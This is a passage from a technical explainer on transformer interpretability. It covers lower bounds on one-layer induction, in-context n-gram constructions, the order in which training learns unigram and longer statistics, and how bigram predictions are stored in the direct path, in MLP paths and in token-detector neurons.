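the layer can't answer every such question correctly. Writing $R$ for the difference between the two sides, they also show that it answers a random question wrongly with probability at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$.

In the game, Faye knows the professions, Grace knows the mothers, and Xavier knows that the question is about John. Faye and Grace can send messages only to Xavier. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen, but Faye doesn't know that he needs Helen's profession, so to be sure he gets it she has to send the whole list, which takes $n \log_2 n$ bits.

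This bound has no unknown constant. For 12 heads of dimension 64 at 16-bit precision, the left side is 12,480, so the bound takes effect at about 1,220 people. With twice as many people, the layer must be wrong at least 18% of the time. The minimum error rate that the bound guarantees never exceeds one third, however long the lists are.

Recognizing valid strings of nested brackets also takes more than one small layer. Both "()(())" and "())(()" contain three opening and three closing brackets, but the second is invalid because its third bracket has no opening bracket to close. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that a one-layer transformer must grow linearly with the length of the text to recognize valid strings, even if nesting depth is limited. With that limit, a recurrent network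 of constant size can do it.

The way Alice and Bob divide the text also matters for the recurrent network. If Alice had the beginning and Bob the end, she would only need to send him the network's small internal state. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore prove that, however the two players divide the tokens, they can compute the output of a one-layer transformer by exchanging $3m(p + \log N)H$ bits, where $m$ is the width, $H$ the number of heads and $N$ the length.

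Two layers are enough to check whether brackets of a single type are balanced, even with no limit on nesting. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a construction that counts each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1. At each position, the first layer averages the values up to and including that position. In "())(()", the running total at the third position is −1, so the average there is −1/3. An MLP replaces each negative average with its absolute value, here 1/3, and every other average with 0. The second layer averages the results over the whole string, giving 1/18 for "())(()" and 0 for "()(())". A string is balanced if this final average and the final running total are both zero.

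Letting the players exchange messages once per layer extends the game to deeper models. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) uses this approach to find longer chains of composition that are hard for a given number of layers.

### Matching longer contexts

Induction uses only the current token to find a match, but a model can also match several tokens at once. In a Markov chain of order $k$, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. If these probabilities differ from text to text, the model has to estimate them from the current text. It can do this by finding every earlier place where the last $k$ tokens occur in the same order and counting which tokens came next. The resulting frequencies are called the conditional $k$-gram.

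For $k = 1$, these are bigram statistics counted within the current text, unlike those in the direct path, which are learned in training. The two-layer model above can produce the in-text statistics if it has no bias towards later positions. After "A C A B D A C D C A", it divides its attention equally between the three matches and gives C two thirds and B one third.

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) showed that three layers with one head each can represent the conditional $k$-gram for any $k$. At each position, the first layer summarizes the last $k$ tokens, including the current one, and the second layer summarizes the $k$ tokens before the current one. The third layer compares the first-layer summary at the final position with the second-layer summaries at earlier positions, and attends to the positions where they match.

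*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduced this to two layers with one head each. For $k = 2$, the construction works as follows:

1. At each position, the first-layer head gives a quarter of its attention to the previous token and three quarters to the one before that. After "A B", the summary is 0.75 A + 0.25 B, and after "B A" it is 0.25 A + 0.75 B, so the weights record the order.
2. An MLP turns this into a summary that includes the current token. It finds the oldest token in the first summary, which is easy because that token always has more than two thirds of the weight, whatever the value of $k$. It then removes that token, adds the current one and rescales the result.
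3. Layer normalization gives all the summaries the same length. The second-layer head compares the end of the text with earlier positions. The similarity is 1 where the two tokens match in order, but only 0.6 where "B A" stands in place of "A B". Multiplying the similarities by a large number makes the head attend only to exact matches.

The MLP replaces the extra layer of the earlier construction. Without MLPs or layer normalization, Rajaraman and colleagues' two-layer construction needs $k$ heads in the first layer, one for each of the $k$ preceding tokens. They also prove that a single head isn't enough to match four or more tokens in a two-layer attention-only model if the first layer attends purely by position.

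The two-layer construction shows what is possible, but it is impractical because its vectors have length $6S + 3$ for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens, or about 300,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

### Three different claims

When people say that one-layer transformers can't do induction, they may mean that no such model can do it, that no small one can, or that training doesn't produce one that does.

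A one-layer model without positional information cannot do it at any size. If the model has positional information, the exclusive-or argument rules out a single attention-only head of any dimension, but not a model with many heads.

Sanford and colleagues' theorem shows that a one-layer model can solve the task only if its size grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. *What One Cannot, Two Can* says that such a model "cannot solve the task unless it is exponentially large", which is true only relative to the two-layer model, whose size grows with the logarithm of the text length.

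At the size of Elhage and colleagues' models, the theorem excludes very little. With 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit precision, $hmp$ is 147,456, but Alice needs to send only 1,023 bits for a text of 2,047 tokens. Rajaraman and colleagues give a bound with explicit constants for a related task, estimating the conditional 3-gram over three symbols to within $1/(3T)$ in a text of length $T$. A one-layer model with $H$ heads and width $d$ can do this only if

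$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge \frac{T}{3}.$$

With the same numbers, this rules out only texts longer than about 38,000 tokens.

These theorems allow any function after the attention layer, including one that decodes thousands of bits packed into a single vector. An attention-only model has only a linear unembedding there, so its limits are probably much tighter. They are tighter for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of $n$ bits contains an odd number of 1s. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) proves that $h$ heads followed by a rational function of degree $q$ can compute parity only if $hq \ge n/4$, regardless of width. A linear function has degree 1, so a model with 12 heads and a linear unembedding can compute parity on at most 48 bits.

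If the precision $p$ were unlimited, a single number could encode the whole text, and the bound on $hmp$ would exclude nothing. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), a more recent technique gives lower bounds for some tasks even at infinite precision.

The third claim is about training, so these theorems can't settle it. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), who found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers. Even when a model is large enough for suitable weights to exist, training may not find them, whether the model has one layer or two. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent succeeds, but only for Markov chains of order 1 and in a simplified model with most of its parts fixed in advance.

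### When one layer can imitate induction

A single layer can give the right answer to an induction problem if something other than the preceding token identifies the right source. For example, it can complete a word split into two tokens when the whole word appeared earlier as one token, because that earlier token contains both pieces.

Ordinary copying can also make a one-layer model seem to perform induction when a text has only one plausible candidate. If a text mentions "John Smith" and later "John" again, a copying head promotes "Smith" because "Smith" often follows "John". If the text also mentions "Mary Jones", the head cannot reliably favor "Smith", because "Jones" is a plausible surname for John as well. The model can then fail for the same reason as in "A B C D A".

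Regular spacing allows another shortcut. If a text repeats the same block of six tokens, the next token is always the one five positions before the current token, and a head that attends by position can copy it without matching any tokens. A test for induction should therefore vary the distance between repetitions.

A head can also look up a token by its position. Bhattamishra and colleagues study a task in which the text ends with a number, such as 17, and the model must output the 17th token. A one-layer transformer can do this for texts of up to $N$ tokens with a width and precision proportional to $\log N$. Each position gets its own vector, nearly at right angles to all the others, and the number 17 has the same vector as position 17. The head puts at least three quarters of its attention on the right token, and an MLP removes the contribution of the other tokens. This is much easier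 than induction because the key at position 17 already contains the information that the query must match.

The same trick works for a table of inputs and outputs if the inputs always come in the same order, because each output's position then identifies its input. If the order varies, the model has to read the input next to each output, and the lower bound applies again.

Changing the architecture can supply the missing information, as the "smeared" keys did in the toy experiment on repeated letters. Sanford and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover smeared keys, because it assumes that each key depends on only one token and its position.

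## The order in which training learns bigrams and longer patterns

As a language model with many layers trains, its predictions first come to match the frequencies of single tokens (unigram statistics), then bigram statistics, and later the statistics of longer sequences. A model that has learned only unigram statistics makes the same prediction after every text. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 before it.

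### Evidence for the sequence

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models on books and Wikipedia for a million steps. Two were transformers, a GPT-2 model and a BERT model, and two were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. BERT fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. At about 200 points in training, Chang and Bergen measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions and the unigram and bigram statistics of the training text.

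All four models first approached the unigram statistics. Their divergence from the bigram statistics also fell, but mostly because the two sets of statistics are similar. A left-to-right model that matches the unigrams perfectly is within 3.86 bits of the bigrams on average. The evidence for a separate bigram stage is that the models then moved away from the unigrams while still approaching the bigrams, and only later moved away from the bigrams too. The unigram stage made some predictions worse, and the surprisal of "lollipop" rose above the level of random guessing because the word is so rare.

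Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times and recorded its surprisal on a million tokens of unseen text. The correlation with unigram surprisals peaked around step 1,000, after about 33 million tokens of training. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams then peaked in that order.

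The text the models generated changed along with these correlations. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". A pure unigram model couldn't favour a phrase like this, so the stages overlap. At the unigram peak, the models' predictions most resemble token frequencies, but the models have already learned some common sequences.

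Grammar tests suggest a slightly different order. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) used 67 sets of sentence pairs, each with one correct and one faulty sentence, and checked which sentence a model found more probable. It then compared the pattern of scores across the sets with those of simpler models. A small four-layer GPT-2 briefly resembled a unigram model at first. For a while it was closer to transformers that ignore word order than to any n-gram model. Later it was closer to the bigram model than to those transformers or the other n-gram models. By this measure, the network learned to use the identity of earlier words before it learned to use their order.

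These scores are a less direct measure than surprisal, because word frequency alone can decide some of the tests. The unigram model got seven of the sets completely right and eight completely wrong. In one set, always ranking "she" or "he" above "herself" or "himself" gives a perfect score. The network did well on this set early in training and worse later, as expected if it began with a simple ranking like this.

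### Other architectures and longer contexts

The order doesn't depend on attention. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including Mamba and RWKV, which don't use transformer attention. All the models passed through the n-gram stages in the same order. As their correlation with longer n-grams rose, their correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

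Chang and Bergen had already suspected that the order of learning follows from the prediction task. They argued that transformers have no architectural reason to favour adjacent tokens, because the models must learn what positions mean. This argument is convincing for BERT but not for GPT-2, which can use its direct path for bigrams. The results for Mamba and RWKV are better evidence that the task matters more than the architecture.

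*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) extends the pattern well beyond five tokens. For each token in a text, it finds the shortest context that gives 90% of the model's full predictive performance. On average, the model learns to predict a token later when this context is longer, and the trend continues past 256 tokens of context.

Traces of the early statistics also remain in trained models. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models encode unigram frequencies along a single direction. In Pythia, this direction is absent at the start of training and appears within a few thousand steps. Bigram weights also remain after the bigram stage.

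A simple reason training learns short patterns first is that the text contains more evidence about them. Every position shows how common "the" is, but only the positions after "want" show what follows "want", and far fewer show what follows "I want". The amount of evidence doesn't explain why training sometimes stops making progress between stages.

### When a one-layer model gets stuck at unigrams

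Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, studied this problem in a one-layer transformer with one head and an MLP, but no layer normalization. The training text is a random string of 0s and 1s, in which a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability $p$ and a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability $q$. The next symbol depends only on the current one, so bigram statistics give the best possible predictions.

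The model can always represent this bigram solution, which is a global minimum of the loss. In a model trained with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, the head supplied about 1% of the size of the vector after the attention layer, so the prediction depended almost entirely on the current symbol. The unigram solution ignores the input and always predicts 1 with probability $\pi_1 = p/(p+q)$, its overall frequency. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, the unigram loss is 0.666 and the bigram loss is 0.619.

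Whether training can get stuck at the unigram solution depends on whether $p + q$ is greater than 1 and whether the embedding and unembedding are tied.

| | Tied weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| $p + q < 1$ | training reached the bigram solution | training reached the bigram solution |
| $p + q > 1$ | the unigram solution is a local minimum, and training often ended there | the unigram solution is a saddle point, and training reached the bigram solution |

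The gradient of the loss is zero at both local minima and saddle points. No small change in the weights lowers the loss at a local minimum, but some small changes do at a saddle point.

The direct path shows why these conditions matter. With two symbols, the model needs only one logit, for the symbol 1. Let $e$ be the vector that the embedding adds when the current symbol is 1, and let $a$ be the output vector. Having a 1 as the current symbol then changes the logit by $s = a \cdot e$. At the unigram solution, both vectors are zero and so is $s$. The slope of the loss there is

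$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \pi_1\, q\, \frac{p+q-1}{p+q}.$$

If $p + q$ is greater than 1, a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0, so the slope is positive and $s$ has to become negative for the loss to fall. But with tied weights, $a = e$ and, as in the tied zero-layer model, $s$ is a squared length and can't be negative. Any small change to $e$ therefore makes the predictions worse. With separate weights, $a$ and $e$ can point in opposite directions, which makes $s$ negative.

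A tied model can still represent the bigram solution because the MLP can reverse the sign, but small changes near the unigram solution don't lead to it. The outcome may therefore depend on the starting weights. *Local to Global* (2024) examines this question for tied models.

Most words rarely follow themselves, so English is more like a chain with $p + q > 1$. However, the theorem covers only two symbols and one layer, and adding layers made a large difference in the experiments. With two or more layers, the loss stayed at the unigram level for a while and then fell to the bigram level, whatever the values of $p$ and $q$ and whether or not the weights were tied.

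When the next symbol depended on the previous symbol instead of the current one, models of every depth that Makkuva and colleagues tried ended up at the unigram solution unless their heads could see only a limited number of recent symbols. A one-layer model succeeded with a window of 40 symbols and failed with one of 100. One likely reason is that a head that starts by spreading its attention over a long text gives very little to the one symbol that matters. Language models do learn trigrams, so this failure can't be general.

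### Errors that cancel out

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain pauses at later stages as well. Their task is the in-text counting described earlier, in which every text has its own transition probabilities. In one experiment, the next token depended on the last two tokens, the vocabulary had 5 tokens, and each text was 32 tokens long. The model had two attention layers, with two heads in the first, and its loss fell in steps:

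1. Both first-layer heads spread their attention evenly over the earlier tokens.
2. Both heads attended to the previous token, and the model counted bigrams.
3. One head moved to the token before that, and the model counted trigrams.

When the next token depended on the previous three tokens, the training loss plateaued near the losses obtained by predicting from unigram, bigram, trigram and 4-gram counts.

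The explanation starts from the gradient of the loss. If $q$ is the model's prediction and $p$ the true probability of the next token, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_b \big(q(b) - p(b)\big)\, \nabla \log q(b)\Big],$$

where the average is over texts. The first factor is the model's error, and the second is how its prediction responds to a change in the weights. Varre and colleagues prove that the gradient is zero if two conditions hold. The response must depend only on the last few tokens (and on the probabilities that generated the text), and the prediction must be correct given those few tokens.

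The phrase "keep … in mind" shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "in" occurs 1,000 times, 20 of them with an earlier "keep", and that "mind" follows only once, in one of those 20 cases. A perfect bigram model gives "mind" a probability of 0.1% after every "in". The true probability is 5% when "keep" is present, so the model's prediction is too low by 0.049 at each of those 20 positions, a total of 0.98. It is too high by 0.001 at each of the other 980, which also totals 0.98. If the weights affect all 1,000 predictions in the same way, the two totals cancel and the gradient is zero. The model could improve by treating the 20 cases differently, but no weight yet responds to "keep".

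Two features of attention produce this situation in Varre and colleagues' model. The first is the softmax, where the derivative of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1 - A)$. This is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when the weight is 0.0001, so tokens with very small attention weights barely affect the gradient.

The second is that an unused head needs two changes at once, because it must produce an output and the next layer must read that output. If both sets of weights are zero, changing either one alone has no effect, so neither receives a gradient. Makkuva and colleagues' unigram solution has the same structure, with $a$ and $e$ both at zero.

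For solutions that count within a text, the gradient vanishes only as the texts become infinitely long and the attention scores infinitely large. A short text gives imprecise counts, and finite scores leave a little attention on every token. Varre and colleagues therefore call these solutions near-stationary. Their theorem doesn't predict how long training pauses near one. They suggest that training eventually leaves because of the curvature of the loss or random noise in the updates.

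The theorem applies to a simplified two-layer model that counts within a text, while the n-gram stages in language models mostly concern statistics stored in the weights. The condition on the gradient is general enough to cover both, but Varre and colleagues don't show that a language model meets it at its bigram stage. A language model's total loss also falls smoothly, without long pauses, though Chang and colleagues found sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens, often at similar points in separate training runs. If different tokens leave the simple stages at different times, the total loss can look smooth even when the loss on individual tokens changes suddenly.

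### First-layer heads before and after induction

A pause can also come just before a model learns induction. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on images of handwritten characters. Each input showed two characters with random labels, then one of them again, and the model had to pick that character's label from five possible labels.

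The loss first stopped falling at about 0.69, where the model gave each of the two labels in the input a probability of one half. Then induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy rose from 50% to 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the first-layer heads also affected the answer directly. They recorded the second layer's attention patterns and values in a normal run, held them fixed, and removed the first-layer heads' outputs. This left the induction mechanism intact. In the finished model, accuracy fell only to 99.98%. In earlier checkpoints, the first-layer heads directly helped reduce the loss.

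Singh and colleagues suggest that the early contribution "perhaps" came from skip-trigrams. Copying skip-trigrams would fit the pause well. A head that attends from the last character to the labels and promotes them would rule out the three absent labels, but wouldn't favor either of the two present. That would lower the loss from 1.61, the level for guessing among five labels, to 0.69, the level for guessing between two. But the ablation shows only that the first-layer heads contributed, and doesn't identify what they computed.

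### How attention and the MLP divide the work

Training can also assign bigrams and patterns from the current text to different parts of a single layer. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) illustrates the two kinds of pattern with "Anna gives a book to". The most common word after "to" is "the", but if the text has mentioned Bob, "Bob" may be a better prediction.

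In the artificial version, each text ends with a trigger token that also appeared earlier. The next token is either a fixed "noise" token or the token that followed the trigger earlier in the text. After enough training, the feed-forward part, which is a single linear layer, predicts the noise token, and attention predicts the token that followed the trigger earlier. Predicting the noise token takes only bigram statistics, so the direct path could do it in an attention-only model.

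One layer is enough because the input at each position already includes an embedding of the previous token, which serves the same purpose as smeared keys. The result therefore doesn't contradict the limits on one-layer induction. It describes where the two patterns end up, not which one the model learns first. The training proofs use attention without a softmax and restrict the attention matrix to a convenient form. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang show that, in the version without noise, ordinary gradient descent on an unrestricted matrix can converge to a different solution.

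## The direct path and other bigram paths in deep models

When layers are added to a zero-layer transformer, its bigram table $W_U W_E$ remains a term in the logits. However, this term no longer has to supply all the bigram statistics, because the added layers can also make predictions from the current token.

### What the other layers leave over

Training adjusts the sum of all the terms, so the direct path only has to supply what the other terms leave out. Elhage and colleagues therefore call it a kind of residual.

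Suppose the other layers raise the logits of all surnames by 5 after any first name. This rule works fairly well after "John", which many surnames can follow. After "Barack", it raises the logits of "Obama" and "Smith" equally. If the logit of "Obama" should be 8 higher than that of "Smith", the direct path has to supply the whole difference. The direct path's entry for a very common pair such as "of the" could be close to zero if other layers already predict it. The size of an entry in a deep model's $W_U W_E$ therefore doesn't reliably indicate how common the bigram is.

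Elhage and colleagues write that the direct path "seems to often help" with bigrams that more general grammatical rules don't describe, and they give "Barack" followed by "Obama" as an example. This is weak evidence, since they don't report the table entry for the pair or compare the direct path's contribution with that of other parts of a model.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measures the importance of different terms in a two-layer attention-only model. The experiment involved recording the model's attention patterns, setting the outputs of all the heads to zero, and then restoring them in stages, noting the loss each time. The paper concludes that the direct path and the individual heads are more worth studying than chains of heads that pass information from one to the next. The experiment measures how much the direct path matters but doesn't identify the bigrams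 it stores.

### The direct path on its own

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) measured how well the direct path predicts bigrams in trained models with MLPs. They set all weights to zero except those of the embedding, the unembedding and layer normalization. They computed the reduced model's surprisal for each token in a sample of web text and correlated it with the surprisal under the true bigram statistics.

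| Model | Whole model | Direct path alone | Embeddings with a fitted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.921 |

The direct path alone is not a good bigram model. Even the correlations of 0.628 and 0.680 may partly reflect token frequency, because common tokens tend to have low surprisal under any reasonable statistics.

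The last column shows that the embeddings of Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small contain much more bigram information than the direct path uses. Fitting a single linear map between the embedding and unembedding to reproduce bigram predictions raises the correlation above 0.9. The layers in between can perform a similar transformation.

These results fit the idea that the direct path holds only a remainder, but they don't confirm it, because a table of mostly noise should also correlate poorly with the full bigram statistics. The models are small and several years old, so the correlations could be different in current ones.

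### Why MLPs add more routes

An MLP processes each position separately, so if its input depends only on the current token, its output does too. Any route from the embedding to the unembedding that passes through one or more MLPs but avoids attention is therefore a bigram path, like the direct path. A model with $n$ MLPs has $2^n$ routes that avoid attention, including the direct path, because a route can either pass through or skip each MLP. GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, has about 4.3 billion. A head that attends only to the current token adds more bigram paths.

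For the first MLP, the calculation is simple. Let $W_I$ be the matrix that reads from the running vector, $W_M$ the matrix that writes to it, and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function between them. Ignoring biases and normalization, the MLP's response to the embedding of a token $t$ adds

$$W_U W_M\, \sigma(W_I W_E\, t)$$

to the logits. The product $W_I W_E$ shows how strongly each token activates each neuron, and $W_U W_M$ shows how each neuron changes each output token's logit.

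These extra routes don't let the model represent bigram tables of higher rank. Each token is still a single vector of the model's width before the unembedding, so the zero-layer model's rank limit applies here too. But the extra routes free the embedding from having to point towards the next token. It can instead record what the current token is, which later layers also need, and the MLPs can turn this into a prediction.

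### Cutting a nonlinear model into paths

The algebra that separates the paths of an attention-only model doesn't work for an MLP. Suppose a neuron applies ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the current token contributes 3 to the input and attention contributes −1, the neuron outputs 2. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

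Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, handle such functions with jets. A jet is a Taylor series cut off after a chosen number of terms, so it describes a function near one point. A jet of order 0 is just the function's value at that point, and a jet of order 1 also includes the slope. For an input that is a sum $x_0 + x_1$, the method takes a jet at each of the two points and averages them. At order 0, this gives

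$$f(x_0 + x_1) \approx w_0 f(x_0) + w_1 f(x_1), \qquad w_0 + w_1 = 1,$$

where neither weight is negative. The difference between the two sides goes into a separate remainder term, so the rewritten model is still exactly equal to the original.

The simplest useful case has two blocks, one attention layer followed by one MLP. Let $e = W_E t$ be the embedding of the current token, $a$ the output of the attention layer, $M$ the MLP, and $N$ the final normalization. The logits are

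$$W_U\, N\big(e + a + M(e + a)\big).$$

The expansion at order 0 has three steps:

1. Split the input to the MLP. The term $M(e + a)$ becomes $w_0 M(e) + w_1 M(a)$ plus a remainder.
2. Split the input to the normalization in the same way. It now has four parts, $e$, $a$, $w_0 M(e)$ and $w_1 M(a)$, and each gets its own weight $v_0, \dots, v_3$.
3. Multiply by $W_U$. This gives four paths from input to output. One goes straight through, one uses only attention, one uses only the MLP, and one uses both.

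The two paths that contain $a$ depend on earlier tokens. Dropping them leaves the bigram part:

$$v_0 W_U N(e) + v_2 W_U N\big(w_0 M(e)\big).$$

The first term is the direct path with the final normalization included. To get a bigram table, one feeds every token in the vocabulary through these two paths and records the logits of every possible next token. This requires no text but a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues used servers with 128 processors and a terabyte of memory. For deeper models, they repeat the expansion at each block, but their bigram tables use only the direct path and paths through a single MLP. In a 32-layer model, that is 33 of the 4.3 billion paths.

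### What goes into the remainder

The ReLU neuron also shows what the table leaves out. With equal weights, the order-0 expansion gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The true output is 2, so the remainder is 0.5. If attention contributes −4 instead of −1, the true output is 0, but the expansion still gives 1.5, so the remainder is −1.5. The bigram part is necessarily the same in both texts, and the remainder contains the effect of the context.

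An expansion of order 1 can be exact for ReLU, but only if the weights change with the input. All the weight has to go on the current token's jet when attention contributes −1 and on the other jet when it contributes −4. A bigram table can't use such weights because it has no context to choose them from. The published version of *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that its n-gram tables use order 0 and equal weights.

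That choice also loses the relative sizes of the terms. The final normalization rescales any vector to a standard size, so in the two-block case $N(e)$ and $N(w_0 M(e))$ enter the table with about the same size. In the real model, the MLP's output might be ten times as long as the embedding and affect the prediction far more.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the remainders of their bigram tables can be large, since a language model does much more than predict from the current token. They compare the method to a Fourier transform, which can reveal something about a signal even if it captures only some of the frequencies. They also report cosine similarities of 0.85 to 1 between expanded and original logits, but these come from a different kind of expansion, applied to particular sentences, and don't measure how accurate the bigram tables are.

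### Bigrams during pretraining

The method's examples come from GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Llama and OLMo models. To study pretraining, Chen and colleagues extracted bigram tables from checkpoints of OLMo-7B over 555,000 training steps, or about 2.5 trillion tokens. The highest-scoring bigrams changed as follows:

| Training step | Examples from the ten highest-scoring bigrams |
|---|---|
| 0 | "ICUirling", "yaml Adam" |
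| 100,000 | "at least", "its own", "VENT thanks" |
| 200,000 | "at least", "your own", "more than" |
| 555,000 | "its own", "make sure", "at least" |

Chen and colleagues also took the 1,000 highest-scoring bigrams at the final step and counted how many of them each earlier checkpoint already ranked among its own top 1,000. The share kept rising steadily after the first 50,000 steps, although the training loss barely improved. They interpret this as continued learning. But the share has to reach 100% at the end by definition, and it would also rise if the table were merely drifting towards its final state. A comparison with real text is more convincing. The probability that the tables assign to the 1,000 most common bigrams in a corpus also grew gradually. (This comparison does need data.)

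The nonsense pair "VENT thanks" is surprising at step 100,000, because other language models come closest to bigram statistics within their first few thousand steps. It may be a meaningless large entry, like the one for "IN" and "utions" in the one-layer model. If so, the table can misrepresent the model's predictions even when the model predicts bigrams well.

"At least" was the top bigram at step 200,000 but had fallen to eighth place by the end of training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned more of the other words that can follow "at". If the direct path is a remainder, paths outside the table could instead have taken over part of the prediction, so the paths in the table no longer had to supply it. Tracking the logit of "least" in the full model alongside the table would help distinguish these explanations.

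### Bigrams after fine-tuning

Comparing a model's bigram tables from before and after further training can show what it learned. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with two versions trained further on code. In both, the top bigram changed from "more than" to "likewise". Programming terms also appeared in the published samples, which contain roughly every 50th bigram from the top 1,000. "Getters" ranked 150th in the general code model, and "**kwargs", which is common in Python code, ranked 700th in the Python model. Many other entries, such as "Protests" and "transportation", have no obvious connection to code.

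They also looked at Llama-2-7B-chat, which its developers had trained with human feedback to avoid harmful answers. They built a set of toxic bigrams from a list of toxic keywords and added up their probabilities in the table.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic output | 21.25 | 0 |
| Probability of toxic bigrams in the table | 0.03445 | 0.03377 |
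| Toxic continuations, prompts with no added context | 38% | 23% |
| Toxic continuations, prompts with strongly toxic context | 88% | 84% |

The benchmark score fell to zero, while the probability of toxic bigrams fell by only 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training hid the model's toxic knowledge without erasing it. The slides for their conference talk, *Jet Expansions* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), give different probabilities without explaining why they differ. In the slides, the probability fell from 0.102 to 0.093, a decrease of about 9%, which is still small.

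The prompting results support this conclusion better than the table does. Suppressing toxic answers depends on context, so much of the change could be in attention, which the bigram table leaves out. The nearly unchanged table shows that a few context-free paths stayed much the same, but those paths may never have had much influence on the toxic answers.

### From paths to components

A table for a single path can suggest what one component does. In OLMo-7B, the path through MLP 3 promotes the ending "-ing", and the one through MLP 1 promotes "-ly" and "else". In Llama-2-7B, MLPs 6 and 18 both promote "-ing". Chen and colleagues checked these roles by removing the MLPs. Removing MLP 3 from OLMo-7B lowered the logits by 0.58, and removing MLP 6 from Llama-2-7B lowered the "-ing" logits by 14.61. Such a drop is evidence of a specific role only if the logits of unrelated tokens fall less.

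Including one attention head in the path turns the table into a table of skip-trigrams, much like those of a one-layer model. Chen and colleagues found several recognizable patterns in the first-layer heads of OLMo-7B:

| Role of the head | Example | Change in logit without the head |
|---|---|---|
| mathematics and LaTeX | "Lemma … let s" | −0.1570 |
| "for … purposes" | "for … use purposes" | −0.0019 |
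| "into account" | "into … account possible" | −0.0001 |

The changes are all in the expected direction, but most are tiny. Removing the mathematics head lowers the odds of the output by about 15%, while removing the "into account" head lowers them by 0.01%. Chen and colleagues suggest that other components may produce the same prediction, and note that their paths exclude the MLPs. A skip-trigram can therefore be easy to find in a deep model's weights but have little effect on its output.

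### Neurons that detect a single token

A more detailed view comes from individual neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and use ReLU, so every neuron is either active or exactly zero. They recorded activations on over 5 million tokens of text and counted a neuron as a token detector if it met three conditions:

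1. One to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. It is active at least 95% of the time when one of these tokens is the current token. Tokens that fail this test don't count.
3. The remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, all in the first half of its layers. The tokens that activate a detector are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Each layer had detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers mostly covered different tokens, so together they covered over 10,000.

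An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running vector. Multiplying the added vector by the unembedding gives the change it would make to the logits if no later layer intervened. The detector for "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and the one for "title" promotes "holder". A detector therefore acts like a small part of a bigram table, linking a few current tokens to their likely successors.

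For over 80% of the detectors, the same vector also lowers the logits of the tokens that activate the neuron. Voita and colleagues see this as a way to remove information about the current token. It would be especially useful in a model with tied weights, where the direct path never lowers a token's own logit.

Later layers can change the effect of these vectors, so the lists of promoted tokens don't show how much the detectors affect the final prediction. Voita and colleagues found detectors in many layers, but Chang and Bergen found that the shift towards the next token happens mainly in the first layer. The two studies used different models and measurements, so both findings could be correct.

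Detectors after attention layers can also respond almost only to the current token. A method that discards every path through attention could miss part of their contribution.

They also make the "Barack" example less convincing for models with MLPs. A neuron promotes "weather patterns", a specific word pair that no general grammatical rule covers. A neuron that detected "Barack" could promote "Obama" in the same way, and the direct path would then not need to contribute.

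## Bigram subnetworks in trained language models

The bigram tables that Chen and colleagues extracted use only a few of the routes through a deep model. Chang and Bergen instead looked for a small set of a trained model's weights that reproduces bigram predictions when all other weights in the attention layers and MLPs are set to zero. They call such a set a bigram subnetwork.

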